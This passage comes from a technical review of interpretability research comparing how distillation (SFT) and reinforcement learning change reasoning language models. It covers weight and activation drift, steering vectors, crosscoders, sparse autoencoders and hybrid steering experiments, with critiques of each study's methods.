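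Weights are only an indirect guide to what a network computes. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines activations, predictions and performance in two models trained from Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One had SFT on correct solutions that Qwen3-32B wrote in thinking mode, and the other had RL with GRPO. Zhu and colleagues also measured this pair's weights and found 18.8% unchanged after SFT and 68.3% after RL.

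To measure the drift in activations, Huan and colleagues ran each model on a set of questions and used principal component analysis to find the two directions in each layer along which the activations varied most. They computed the average position along these directions, averaged it over layers, and measured the distance between the results before and after training. Each score in the table is a percentage averaged over four benchmarks.

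| | Base model | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, score | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, score | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Non-reasoning tasks, score | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |
| Mathematics, drift | – | 19.2 | 8.5 |
| Other reasoning, drift | – | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| Non-reasoning tasks, drift | – | 38.2 | 36.9 |

(Huan and colleagues print 60.0 as the RL model's average for other reasoning, but its four scores average 51.0.)

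On reasoning questions, the activations drifted about half as far after RL as after SFT. On non-reasoning questions, both models drifted by nearly the same amount, yet the SFT model lost more than half of the base model's score and the RL model improved on it. This doesn't fit well with Huan and colleagues' suggestion that larger drift explains why SFT models lose general abilities. The drift measure averages the activations and keeps only two directions, which discards most of the information in them, so it may miss the changes that hurt the SFT model.

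For predictions, Huan and colleagues had each trained model write an answer and then checked how highly the base model ranked every token of it. Like the perplexity test by Yue and colleagues, this compares two models on the same text. The RL model's tokens were on average 0.98 places lower in the base model's ranking than in its own. For an SFT model, the figure was 10.6. The KL divergence from the base model on MATH-500 was 0.084 for the RL model and 0.372 for the SFT model. (Both SFT figures come from a variant that learned from the teacher's shorter, non-thinking answers, so they don't describe a model that imitates long reasoning.)

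In one example, when a user asked for a resignation email, only 14 tokens in the RL model's response differed in rank from the base model's predictions, compared with 158 in an SFT model's response. The 158 included many instances of "Wait" and "Hmm", which have no obvious place in such a task. These counts aren't adjusted for length, and a model that deliberates before writing an email produces more tokens that could differ. The example still suggests that SFT had taught the model to deliberate whatever the request, while RL had adjusted the model's choices at a few points.

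### Is forgetting a property of imitation?

Some of the SFT model's large losses on non-reasoning tasks may not be losses of knowledge. It scored 2.3% on HaluEval, a test of whether a model can recognize when a statement contains made-up information. Guessing should score about 50%, so the model probably failed to answer in the format required for grading, which is still a failure for a user.

The learning rate is again a serious confounder. Huan and colleagues used 0.00005 for SFT and 0.000001 for RL, a fiftyfold difference. In the distillation experiments described above, a fivefold difference was enough to cause most of the forgetting, and students trained with the forward KL loss learned the task just as well at the lower rate. A fairer test would repeat the SFT run at several lower rates and compare models with equal scores in mathematics.

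Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 public models and computed a transferability index for each, which is the relative gain on other tasks divided by the relative gain in mathematics, times 100. On non-reasoning tasks, models with SFT usually scored below zero and RL-trained models usually scored above it. There were exceptions. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an SFT model, lost very little, with an index of −3.1, while DAPO-32B, a zero-RL model, had −6.8. S1.1-7B, also a product of SFT, had −166. SFT models vary so widely that "distilled" is a poor predictor of how much a model has forgotten, and the most popular proxies are among those that forgot least.

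### What this means for tools built on the base model

Researchers often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a base model and want to use it on the reasoning models derived from that base. The results above suggest that it would usually work better on a model trained with RLVR than on a distilled one, because RLVR tends to change both weights and activations less. By the same reasoning, an SAE trained on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B should work well on DeepScaleR, though this is less certain for JustRL. These are inferences, because the studies in this section measured weights, average activations and predictions, and none ran an SAE on the trained models.

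Sparse changes to the weights don't produce sparse changes to the activations. If a unit in the network adds up 4,096 inputs and 77% of its weights are unchanged, more than 900 weights have still changed, so its output will almost always shift at least a little. An SAE can probably absorb a small shift, but the percentage of unchanged weights doesn't measure how large the shift is.

The size of a weight change is also a poor guide to its effect. Zhu and colleagues rotated matrices inside Qwen3-4B-Base, which altered many weights without changing the outputs. Yu and colleagues found that on-policy distillation from DeepScaleR changed the weights by only 0.05% and raised the AIME 2024 score by about ten points. SFT on DeepScaleR's answers changed the weights 17 times as much and raised the score by slightly less.

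A base-model SAE could therefore mislead even when it appears to fit an RL-trained model well. Its dictionary contains only features learned from the base model's activations. If RL had created a new feature, the SAE would have to represent it as a mixture of old ones or leave it in the reconstruction error. A researcher who looked only at the list of active features might then conclude that RL had only reused existing features.

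## What have studies of distilled models found inside them?

Researchers examine a network's activations and intervene on them to find out what training has changed inside it. Much of this work uses the R1-Distill models, and it has produced good evidence about them. But most of the studies compare a distilled model only with its base model, so it is hard to tell how far their findings apply to RL-trained models.

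### A direction that triggers backtracking

R1's students often backtrack. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the source of this habit in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They built a steering vector in four steps:

1. A Claude model wrote 300 prompts in ten categories, and the student answered them.
2. GPT-4o marked the sentences in which the student backtracked.
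3. The researchers ran a model over these texts and averaged its residual stream at positions shortly before each marked sentence.
4. They subtracted the average taken over the whole set of texts, whether or not backtracking followed.

The positions in step 3 matter because a vector taken at the word "Wait" might encode only that word, while one taken earlier is more likely to capture whatever leads to it. Steering worked best at layer 10 of 32 with vectors taken 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually near the start of the previous sentence.

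Ward and colleagues carried out step 3 on both the student and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, using the same student-written texts. The two resulting vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74 (an angle of about 42 degrees). Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would almost always have a similarity within 0.05 of zero. But some similarity is expected here, because the student is a fine-tuned copy of the base model and both read the same texts.

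When the researchers steered the student by adding the base-derived vector to its activations, it backtracked about as much as it did with its own vector. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. So the base model already represents something that can trigger backtracking, but only in the student. Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning repurposed an existing representation instead of building the whole mechanism from scratch.

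They also checked that the vector doesn't just make certain words more likely. The layer-10 base-derived vector did not favour "wait" or "but" when projected onto the output vocabulary. Vectors from later layers did favour such words, but they were worse at causing backtracking. Vectors for deduction and for setting up a problem had much weaker effects. So did random noise, although noise alone noticeably increased the use of "Wait".

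The direction only partly explains backtracking. It is present throughout ordinary reasoning, and the student sometimes backtracks without it or fails to backtrack when it is there. Ward and colleagues suspect that several such signals combine. Their measure of backtracking, the share of words that are "wait" or "hmm", is also rough. At the strongest steering they checked, GPT-4o judged fewer than half of the sentences flagged by this measure to be real backtracking, though the researchers' own reading put the share at about 83%. They studied one model and describe the result mainly as proof that such representations exist in base models.

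### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder can find differences between models that nobody was looking for, whereas building a steering vector requires a researcher to choose a behaviour in advance. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. For each token, it computes one list of feature strengths from both models' activations and uses that list to reconstruct both sets. Each feature therefore has a single strength but two directions, one per model. If a feature helps to reconstruct only the student's activations, its direction for the base model should shrink towards zero length.

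Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, trained crosscoders with 32,768 features on the 1.5B, 7B and 14B Qwen students and their base models. They scored each feature $k$ by the relative length of its two directions:

$$s_k = \frac{\lVert d_k^{\text{student}}\rVert}{\lVert d_k^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_k^{\text{student}}\rVert}$$

A score of 0.5 means the feature is equally important in both models, and a score near 1 means it appears to belong to the student alone. Most features scored close to 0.5. Among the 100 highest-scoring features, Baek and Tegmark found some for noticing a possible mistake and for verifying a result. The average score was highest for the 14B student, which they take as a sign that larger students may develop more features of their own.

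They then tested whether such features affect what the model writes. They switched off features that scored above 0.5 and were often active on words such as "Wait", "Therefore" or "Alternatively". The student became much less likely to write those words, while the base model hardly changed. The choice of features partly explains this difference, because a score above 0.5 means the feature's direction is longer in the student, so removing it disturbs the student more.

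Steering experiments provide separate evidence. Strengthening one feature made a distilled model repeatedly check its answer to "What is 5-1?", while strengthening another made a distilled model solve a number sequence briefly and without reconsidering.

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, used a crosscoder on R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model to study the moment just before the distilled model writes "wait". They estimated how much the probability of "wait" would fall if each of 32,768 features were switched off on its own. Running the model once per feature would have been too slow, so they used the gradient, which measures how the probability responds to a small change in the activations. For example, if a feature has strength 2 and each unit of it raises the probability by 0.03, its estimated contribution is 0.06.

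Many of the 50 features that most promoted "wait" seemed to do little more than output the word, and strengthening them often produced an endless string of "wait". The 50 features that most suppressed it were more varied. Some made the student return to its starting point or express uncertainty, while others made it recall loosely related facts or wrap up its answer. A feature that lowers the chance of "wait" can therefore still be part of the student's reasoning.

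Most of these steering tests used a single problem. For four features, Troitskii and colleagues also measured accuracy on 100 MATH-500 problems. The student solved 81 without steering and between 79 and 84 when steered with each of three features, differences that could be due to chance. Steering with the fourth, one of the promoting features, lowered the score to 61. All four features made the answers longer, by 21% to 45%.

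### When a shared feature looks unique

The crosscoders in both studies can wrongly mark a feature as unique to the student. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced this problem to the part of the loss that keeps features sparse, which penalizes each feature by its strength times the combined length of its two directions.

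The crosscoder's penalty on direction length can remove a direction that the base model uses. Suppose a concept contributes 1.0 to the student's activations and 0.2 to the base model's, and the feature's strength is fixed at 1. For each model, training gives the feature a direction whose length $d$ minimizes $(c-d)^2 + 0.5d$, where $c$ is the concept's contribution. The minimum is at $d = c - 0.25$, or at zero if that is negative. The student's direction therefore has length 0.75 and the base model's has length zero. The feature then looks exclusive to the student, although the base model contains the concept too.

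A crosscoder can also split one shared concept into two features. A shared feature with strength 2 and a direction of length 1 in each model has a penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. A student-only feature and a base-only feature with the same strength and direction lengths have a combined penalty of 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4. Both solutions also reconstruct the activations equally well, so their total loss is the same and training does not favor the shared feature.

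Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling to test for such errors. It takes a feature's direction in the fine-tuned model and finds the multiple of it that best fits each model's activations. The ratio of the original model's multiple to the fine-tuned model's is near 0 for a new feature and near 1 for one equally present in both. They counted a supposedly unique feature as false if the ratio exceeded 0.6.

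They also tried a BatchTopK crosscoder, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest feature activations in each batch and doesn't penalize vector length. A shared feature uses one of those activations, while a split pair uses two, so training favors keeping shared concepts together.

| Original model and fine-tuned model | Marked unique by the standard crosscoder | Of these, false | Marked unique by BatchTopK | Of these, false |
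|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B and its chat version | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its chat version | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

(The features specific to the Gemma chat model included several related to refusing requests.)

Baek and Tegmark used the standard loss, as did Troitskii and colleagues, who advise caution about which features belong to which model. We can't tell how many of the features they call unique are mislabelled, but error rates of a half to two-thirds in the chat models are high enough that each feature needs checking. Their steering results are more reliable, because a feature can affect the student's behaviour whether or not the base model has it.

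The last row of the table compares a distilled model with a descendant trained by RL. Even a long RL run produced no features that BatchTopK marked as new, which fits the very small weight changes that others measured when RL followed distillation. This is encouraging for anyone using the student as a proxy for this kind of mixed model, but BatchTopK favours shared features. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model is chosen over one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. A crosscoder also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in new situations, and RL could have a large effect just by changing when old features are active.

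### Features of reasoning or of reasoning words?

Other studies train an ordinary SAE on the student alone. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, trained one with 65,536 features on layer 19 of R1-Distill-Llama-8B. To find features related to reasoning, they chose ten words that are much more common in R1's reasoning than in ordinary worked solutions. They then gave each feature $i$ the score

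$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = H_i^{0.7}\,\frac{\mu_i^{\text{near}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{near}}} - \frac{\mu_i^{\text{far}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{far}}}$$

where $\mu_i^{\text{near}}$ is the feature's average strength from two tokens before one of the words to three tokens after it, and $\mu_i^{\text{far}}$ is its average strength elsewhere. $H_i$ runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when the feature responds equally to all ten words, so a detector for a single word scores poorly.

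Galichin and colleagues read examples for the 200 highest-scoring features and judged that 46 represented uncertainty, exploration or reflection. Strengthening one of them raised the student's score on AIME 2024 from 53.3% to 66.7%, or four more problems out of 30, taking the most common of four answers to each problem. This was the best AIME result among the seven features they report. The largest gain on MATH-500 was 2.2 points, but part of it may be due to selection, because they had used MATH-500 to pick out promising features. Two of the seven features, including the one with the best AIME result, made answers shorter on every benchmark.

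In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such features track only the words. They examined several models, including R1-Distill-Llama-8B with the SAE from Galichin and colleagues. They took the 100 features that best separated reasoning text from ordinary web text, then inserted into the web text a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each feature. With two different sets of reasoning text, 77 and 59 of the 100 features became significantly more active, although the insertions had not turned the web text into reasoning.

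For 20 of the remaining features in each set, the language model Gemini 3 Pro tried to write counterexamples. It wrote non-reasoning passages that activated the feature and reworded real reasoning so that the feature barely activated. None of the 40 features met the researchers' standard for a genuine reasoning feature. The instruction-tuned Gemma models gave similar results, so the finding isn't specific to distilled models.

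Ma and colleagues suggest that sparsity itself favours words, because the word "wait" can occupy one strong direction, while the different ways of reconsidering a step are spread across many weak ones. If the sparsity penalty removes any component weaker than 0.25, a word with strength 1 is kept. The same total energy spread evenly over 100 directions has a strength of only 0.1 in each, so all of it is removed.

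These results mean that a feature's label and its top examples are not enough to show that it represents reasoning. They don't directly refute Galichin and colleagues, though. Ma and colleagues selected features by a different score, so they may not have tested the same 46, and their steering experiments used only Gemma. They also cut texts into 64-token pieces, which leave little context for a feature that depends on a long argument. And they acknowledge that many features acting together could represent reasoning.

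Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, compared R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with and without thinking. They turned thinking off by leaving the thinking section empty, which makes the model go straight to its solution. They trained one SAE on activations with thinking and another on activations without it, both at layer 13. With thinking, the same few features dominated on both easy and hard problems. The strongest had an average activation of 75.2 on easy problems and 73.9 on hard ones.

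Cheng and colleagues suppressed the three most active thinking features, one at a time. The student wrote less mathematical notation and almost never put its answer in the required box. Suppressing one of the features made the output more repetitive and 454% longer, with many more phrases like "let me think". They infer that reasoning and formatting share a mechanism, and that chains of thought depend on fragile coordination between a few features. A simpler explanation is that removing any feature this active pushes the network far from its normal state, whatever the feature represents. The comparison between the two modes is also uncertain because the two SAEs differed in amount of training data, batch size and number of passes.

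### Which sentences determine the answer

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, analyzed responses from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B at the level of whole sentences. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time and took one correct and one incorrect response to each. The responses averaged 144 sentences.

Bogdan and colleagues measured a sentence's importance by how much it changed the model's final answers. They let the model continue to the end rather than stopping it before and after the sentence and making it answer immediately. Calculations matter most when the model is stopped this way, but an earlier plan may have made a calculation inevitable. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 from the point just before it. From the second set, they used only those in which the model replaced the sentence with one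 that had a different meaning. The sentence's importance is the KL divergence between the two sets of final answers. If all the wrong answers agree, and 50% of the answers are right without the sentence and 90% with it, its importance is 0.51. It would be zero if the percentages were the same.

Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt, including those that backtracked, were more important than calculations. An analysis of attention (how one position in a text draws on earlier ones) gave similar results. Some attention heads, which the researchers call receiver heads, focused on a few earlier sentences, often plans, doubts and checks. Disabling these heads reduced accuracy more than disabling random ones. The distilled model's receiver heads also appeared to focus more narrowly than those of its base model.

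The methods agreed modestly, with an average correlation of 0.22 between the attention a sentence received from these heads and its effect on later sentences. Resampling is the easiest of the methods to repeat on other models because it only requires having the model continue a given text, without access to its activations.

### What a comparison with the base model leaves open

The studies make claims of very different breadth.

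| Study | Main model | Compared with | Broader claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward and colleagues | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Its base model | Reasoning fine-tuning repurposes representations in base models |
| Baek and Tegmark | R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B to 14B | Their base models | Distillation creates distinctive reasoning features |
| Troitskii and colleagues | R1-Distill-Llama-8B, called "R1" for short | Its base model | States before "wait" shape the reasoning that follows |
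| Galichin and colleagues | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Its base model | Reasoning features exist only in reasoning models |
| Cheng and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Itself, without thinking | Chains of thought rely on a few finely balanced features |
| Bogdan and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Its base model, for attention | A few sentences anchor the reasoning of reasoning models |

Baek and Tegmark limit their claim to distilled models. Galichin and colleagues and Bogdan and colleagues include other models in appendices, but none of the main experiments includes an RL-trained model from the same base. Later summaries tend to omit such limits. For example, the survey by Hu and colleagues cites Ward and colleagues, among others, for abilities already present in base models and concludes that "RL-trained models learn when to activate them". But the student that Ward and colleagues studied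 was trained without RL.

A feature that a student has and its base model lacks could have at least three origins. It might come from any training that produces long, self-correcting reasoning, in which case an RL-trained model from the same base should have it too. It might come from imitation, for example because a student has to predict when its teacher will switch approaches. We would then expect it in students of other reasoning models, but not in a model that learned only by RL. Or it might come from R1's own style, including the conversational voice that DeepSeek's annotators gave it, in which case students of a teacher that writes differently should lack it.

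The training text makes R1's style especially hard to rule out. Baek and Tegmark trained their dictionaries partly on OpenThoughts-114k, whose reasoning R1 wrote, and so did Galichin and colleagues. A dictionary learns features useful for describing its training text, so theirs are likely to include R1's verbal habits. Comparing the student with its base model can't separate the three explanations, because under all three the student would have the feature and the base model wouldn't.

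## Do imitation and RL build on the same internal mechanisms?

Researchers have to examine the internals of RL-trained models as well as distilled ones to learn whether a feature of a distilled model comes from imitation or from any training that produces long reasoning. Two studies, using different tools, both found differences between the two kinds of model. The better-supported study suggests that RL mostly changes when a model uses abilities its base model already has, while distillation from R1 changes more than that. But it compares only one family of zero-RL models with one family of distilled models.

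### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) introduced constructive model diffing in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They try to turn the base model into the reasoning model by adding a few simple parts, then measure how much accuracy the base model gains, whereas a crosscoder looks for differences between two finished networks. If a few parts are enough, the base model must already have contained most of what the reasoning model uses.

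Venhoff and colleagues distinguish mechanisms from heuristics. A mechanism is one kind of reasoning step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, and a heuristic determines when to take that step. In their construction, the mechanisms have to come from the base model, and only the heuristic comes from the reasoning model.

The method starts by sorting the reasoning model's sentences into categories. The researchers collected the model's answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style test in many subjects, and averaged the activations over the tokens of each sentence. They then trained an SAE on these averages. The SAEs they chose had 5 to 15 features, compared with tens of thousands in earlier studies, and only a few were active for any sentence. An SAE this small can't have a feature for each common word, so it has to capture the broadest differences between sentences. A language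 model then named each category after reading examples from it. The names for the 7B Open-Reasoner-Zero model include "Performing Calculation Steps" and "Listing Given Data", and those for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B include "Metacognitive Self-Prompts".

For one SAE, 14 of the 15 names matched a label written by a person. When the researchers retrained the same SAE with different random seeds, 93% of its features had a counterpart in the other runs, defined as a feature with a cosine similarity above 0.7. That threshold may be too lenient. In the first version of the paper, the features within a single SAE had similarities close to 1 with each other. If that is still true, even unrelated features could count as counterparts.

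The next stage finds a steering vector in the base model for each category:

1. The reasoning model answers 9,794 training questions, writing up to 2,048 tokens for each.
2. The base model processes the same text and predicts each next token. The researchers keep the positions where its first choice differs from what the reasoning model wrote.
3. The SAE assigns each of these positions to a category, using the reasoning model's activations.
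4. Training adjusts one vector per category so that adding it makes the base model more likely to produce the reasoning model's token.

The base model's own weights stay fixed. If $h_p$ is its residual stream at position $p$ and the SAE has chosen category $c$, the steered activation is

$$h'_p = h_p + \alpha_c(h_p)\,v_c$$

where $v_c$ is the vector for that category and $\alpha_c(h_p)$ is its strength, which a small extra network computes from the base model's activations. The addition happens at a single layer, a little over a third of the way through the network.

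In the last stage, a hybrid runs both models side by side. When they agree on the next token, the hybrid writes it. When they disagree, the SAE identifies a category from the reasoning model's activations, the program adds the matching vector to the base model, and the base model generates the token. Suppose the hybrid has just written "so x = 4". The base model would continue with "The answer is", while the reasoning model would continue with "Let's check". If the strongest category is verification, the program adds the verification vector to the base model, but the base model still has to generate the words and do the checking itself.

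In one published example, the problem was to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| for a quadratic that stays between −1 and 1 on an interval. The hybrid first got 1, then wrote "this seems to be an underestimation", tried specific values and found the correct answer, 17. The program steered about 12% of the tokens. The base model alone got the problem wrong.

### How much of the gap the hybrids closed

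Venhoff and colleagues tested four zero-RL models from the Open-Reasoner-Zero family, four R1-Distill models and the mixed model QwQ-32B. Their main measure is the gap recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning model} - \text{base}}$$

The fairest comparison is at 32B, where both kinds of reasoning model started from Qwen2.5-32B. On MATH-500, the percentages of problems solved were:

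| Reasoning model | Base model | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | about 61 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 59.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | about 61 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 14.8% |

Both reasoning models score roughly 35 points higher than the base model. The hybrid guided by the RL-trained model gained about 21 of those points, and the one guided by the distilled model gained about 5, even though more of its tokens were steered (23% compared with 12%). The gap between the two hybrids is 77 problems out of 500, which is too large to be chance.

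The abstract reports an average recovery of roughly 76% for RL and 11% for distillation across MATH-500, GSM8K and 1,000 further competition problems. In the full results, the four purely distilled pairs average about 8.5%, so the 11% appears to include QwQ-32B, which recovered about 20%. This doesn't alter the conclusion, but it matters for choosing a proxy, because QwQ-32B had RL after its SFT and yet is much closer by this measure to the distilled models than to the zero-RL ones. That result fits the evidence from weights and writing that RL after distillation leaves a model close to where it started.

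The effect of size is less clear. Recovery for the distilled models rose from near zero in the two smallest pairs to between 15% and 20% at 14B and 32B. For the zero-RL models, recovery on MATH-500 was 95.3% at 0.5B, 82.7% at 1.5B, 49.7% at 7B and 59.8% at 32B. If recovery keeps rising with size for distilled models but not for zero-RL ones, the gap could be much smaller in a model as large as R1. The two 1.5B models are also not fully comparable, because the distilled one started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and the zero-RL one from the general Qwen2.5-1.5B.

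Part of the high recovery in small zero-RL models may have little to do with reasoning. The base model received only a question and "A:", while the reasoning models were also told to work step by step and put the answer in a box. A hybrid could gain points just by setting out its work and stating its answer clearly. In the 0.5B pair, about 30% of the steering was in the category "Answer Declarations". At 32B, the prompt difference can't explain the gap between the two hybrids, because both used the same base model and the same prompt.

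### Does a failed hybrid prove that distillation built something new?

From these results, Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation adds new ones. The plain-language summary on the conference's page for *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* states the conclusion about distillation more firmly, describing what imitation taught as "genuinely new skills".

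The claim about RL has better support than the claim about distillation, because a successful hybrid is more informative than a failed one. If simple steering brings a base model most of the way to the RL-trained model's accuracy, the base model must already have been able to carry out most of the steps. If steering fails, the reasoning model may have new mechanisms, or the base model may have the right mechanisms but need a more complex intervention than one vector at one layer. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that low recovery may reflect a limit of how they built the hybrid.

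They argue that the vectors must be at fault, because the two kinds of reasoning model have similar accuracy and their SAE categories are of similar quality. But the published chart of category quality rescales the scores separately for each model, so it can't be used to compare models. The usage statistics suggest that some distilled models had poor categories. When R1-Distill-Qwen-14B guided the steering on MATH-500, 82% of the steering fell under "Problem Restatement" and 17% under "Metacognitive Markers". The hybrid was therefore almost always choosing between two vectors, so it had little opportunity to apply a subtle heuristic. The 32B zero-RL model spread its steering much more widely, with 37% in its most common category.

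The 2,048-token cutoff could also have put the distilled models at a disadvantage. Models distilled from R1 often write more than that even on moderately hard problems, so the vectors may have been trained mostly on the beginnings of their answers, before much checking or backtracking.

The gap could also come from knowledge the base model lacks, which is how Kim and colleagues explain the wider abilities of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. A vector that means "recall a relevant formula" can't help a model that doesn't know the formula. On this account, the hybrid would fail even if the distilled model and its base shared every reasoning mechanism. Knowledge is less likely to explain the whole gap at 32B, where the zero-RL model, which had no teacher, was nearly as accurate as the distilled one.

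The success of the RL hybrids also has a simpler explanation. Steering happens only when the reasoning model's top token differs from the base model's, so each intervention identifies a token to avoid. Suppose the base model gives "+" a probability of 0.50 and "−" a probability of 0.45, and the reasoning model's top token is "−". Almost any push away from "+" will then produce the right sign, whatever the vector's category. This would work better for RL-trained models, because the base model usually ranks the tokens they choose near the top, as Huan and colleagues found.

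*Sparse but Critical* reaches a similar view of RLVR from predictions alone. It describes an RL-trained model as almost identical to its base model except at a few decision points, where it turns towards solutions the base model could also have reached. This supports the idea that RL redirects existing abilities, but doesn't show that those abilities are divided into the mechanisms named in the SAE categories.

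Besides the recovery scores, Venhoff and colleagues report that the vectors trained for zero-RL models reached a lower loss than those for distilled models. The hybrids used these same vectors, so the difference in loss is largely a cause of the difference in recovery, although Venhoff and colleagues describe the two findings as independent and in agreement. The losses are also hard to compare, because each one measures how well a steered base model predicts a different model's text, and R1's conversational style may be harder to predict.

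All four zero-RL models came from one project, which used PPO on one collection of problems, and all four distilled models learned from the same R1 dataset. The results might therefore reflect the difference between Open-Reasoner-Zero and R1 as sources of reasoning, rather than the difference between RL and imitation. Training a student on Open-Reasoner-Zero's answers could separate these explanations. If that student's hybrid recovered 60% of the gap, the low scores would come from R1's text and not from imitation.

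### How the conclusion changed between versions

The first version of the paper, from October 2025, had the same title but reached a different conclusion. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied four distilled models and QwQ-32B, but no zero-RL models. They reported that hybrids recovered up to 91% of the gap, and concluded that RLVR primarily teaches models when to use abilities they already have. They also suggested that distillation might likewise teach small models when to use different strategies.

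The evidence for that claim about RLVR came from four models with no RL and one that had SFT first. The 91% was for QwQ-32B, which the paper labelled an RLVR model. When the researchers added zero-RL models, the claim held for those but failed for the distilled models that had supplied most of the original evidence. This is a clear example of the risk in using distilled models as proxies for RL-trained ones.

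New models were not the only change, however. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B appears in both versions with the same base model and the same test, and its recovery fell by nearly three-quarters:

| | October 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.4 | about 61 |
| Hybrid | 74.6 | 66.4 |
| Reasoning model | 86.0 | 97.5 |
| Gap recovered | 57.1% | 14.8% |
| Training examples for the vectors | Sentences the base model found unlikely | Tokens on which the two models disagreed |
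| Prompt for the base model | Asked for step-by-step reasoning | Question only |
| Strength of steering | Chosen from several candidates by the reasoning model | Computed by a small network |

The reasoning model's higher score accounts for some of the fall. With that score at 97.5, the hybrid would have closed only about 40% of the gap even if it had gained 15.2 points, as it did in 2025. The rest of the fall comes from the hybrid's smaller gain of about 5 points in the new version.

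The last row of the table may explain why. In 2025, the program steered the base model at several strengths to produce candidate tokens, then kept the one to which the reasoning model gave the highest probability. It tried six strengths for the 32B models. For smaller models, it could combine ten strengths with five choices of how much of the preceding text to steer, giving up to 50 candidates. The reasoning model therefore influenced the choice of words as well as the timing. It has much less influence in the 2026 method, so that method's results are a better test of what the base model can do.

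The ablations in the 2025 version also suggest that much of the gain didn't depend on the right vectors. Venhoff and colleagues took the hybrid guided by QwQ-32B and removed or scrambled one part at a time:

| Version of the hybrid | MATH-500 | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 84.4 | 91% |
| Random choice of category | 77.8 | 63% |
| Random vectors in place of the trained ones | 77.2 | 60% |
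| No category vectors at all | 76.8 | 58% |

(The last two percentages and the one for random categories follow from the paper's scores of 63.4 for the base model and 86.4 for QwQ-32B.) All the incomplete versions kept a general "bias" vector, which pushed the base model towards the reasoning model's way of writing regardless of category. Using the correct vectors at the correct moments added about seven points, but roughly two-thirds of the gain remained without them. For the 2026 version, the researchers ran ablations on only two zero-RL pairs, so the cause of the smaller gains in the distilled pairs remains unclear.

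The base scores indicate roughly how precise these figures are. In the 2025 results, the same Qwen2.5-32B scored 59.4% in one row and 63.4% in another. Those four points are 15% of the gap between that model and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, so a 15-point difference in recovery means little. The difference at 32B, between 60% and 15%, is much larger at 45 points.

The 2026 results also support the claim about RL in Hu and colleagues' survey better than the studies of student models that the survey cites, because the 2026 results include models trained with RL alone.

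### A reused direction can feed a new circuit

The idea that distillation installs new mechanisms seems to conflict with Ward and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning repurposed a backtracking direction already present in Llama-3.1-8B. Venhoff and colleagues included that model and its distilled student as one of their two smallest distilled pairs, and steering recovered essentially nothing in either pair.

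The two results fit together if the student reused an old signal but gained a new connection from that signal to its output. Suppose both models have a direction that grows stronger when a step looks doubtful. In the student, a later layer adds 0.5 to the logit of "Wait" for every unit along this direction. In the base model, no later layer links the direction to "Wait". If a researcher adds six units along the direction in each model, the student's logit rises by 3, which multiplies the odds of "Wait" by about 20, while the base model's logit doesn't change.

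A circuit can contain old parts and still do something that the original network couldn't. Ward and colleagues found that a direction from the base model made the student backtrack but had no such effect on the base model itself. The student repurposed a signal that the base model already had, but the mechanism that turns this signal into text is new.

Zero-RL training could also reuse the signal, but the hybrids suggest that it relies more on paths that already work in the base model. If so, a vector that triggers backtracking in a zero-RL model should often trigger it in the base model too, unlike the vector in the Llama pair. This is a prediction, because Ward and colleagues didn't test an RL-trained model. If a signal is found in both a student and its base model, findings about the signal might be safer to generalize than findings about how the student responds to it, because an RL-trained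 model from that base has a fair chance of having the signal but may lack the student's machinery for responding to it.

### Attention heads that appear during training

In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) looked for new mechanisms by tracing circuits. A circuit is the set of attention heads and other components that matter most for a behaviour, and the connections between them. A 1.5B Qwen model has 336 attention heads.

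Park and colleagues estimated the importance of each connection with gradients, as Troitskii and colleagues did for crosscoder features:

1. They prepared two versions of a problem, one followed by the start of an answer in the model's own style and the other by an answer in a different model's style.
2. For each connection, they measured how much the sending component's output differed between the two versions.
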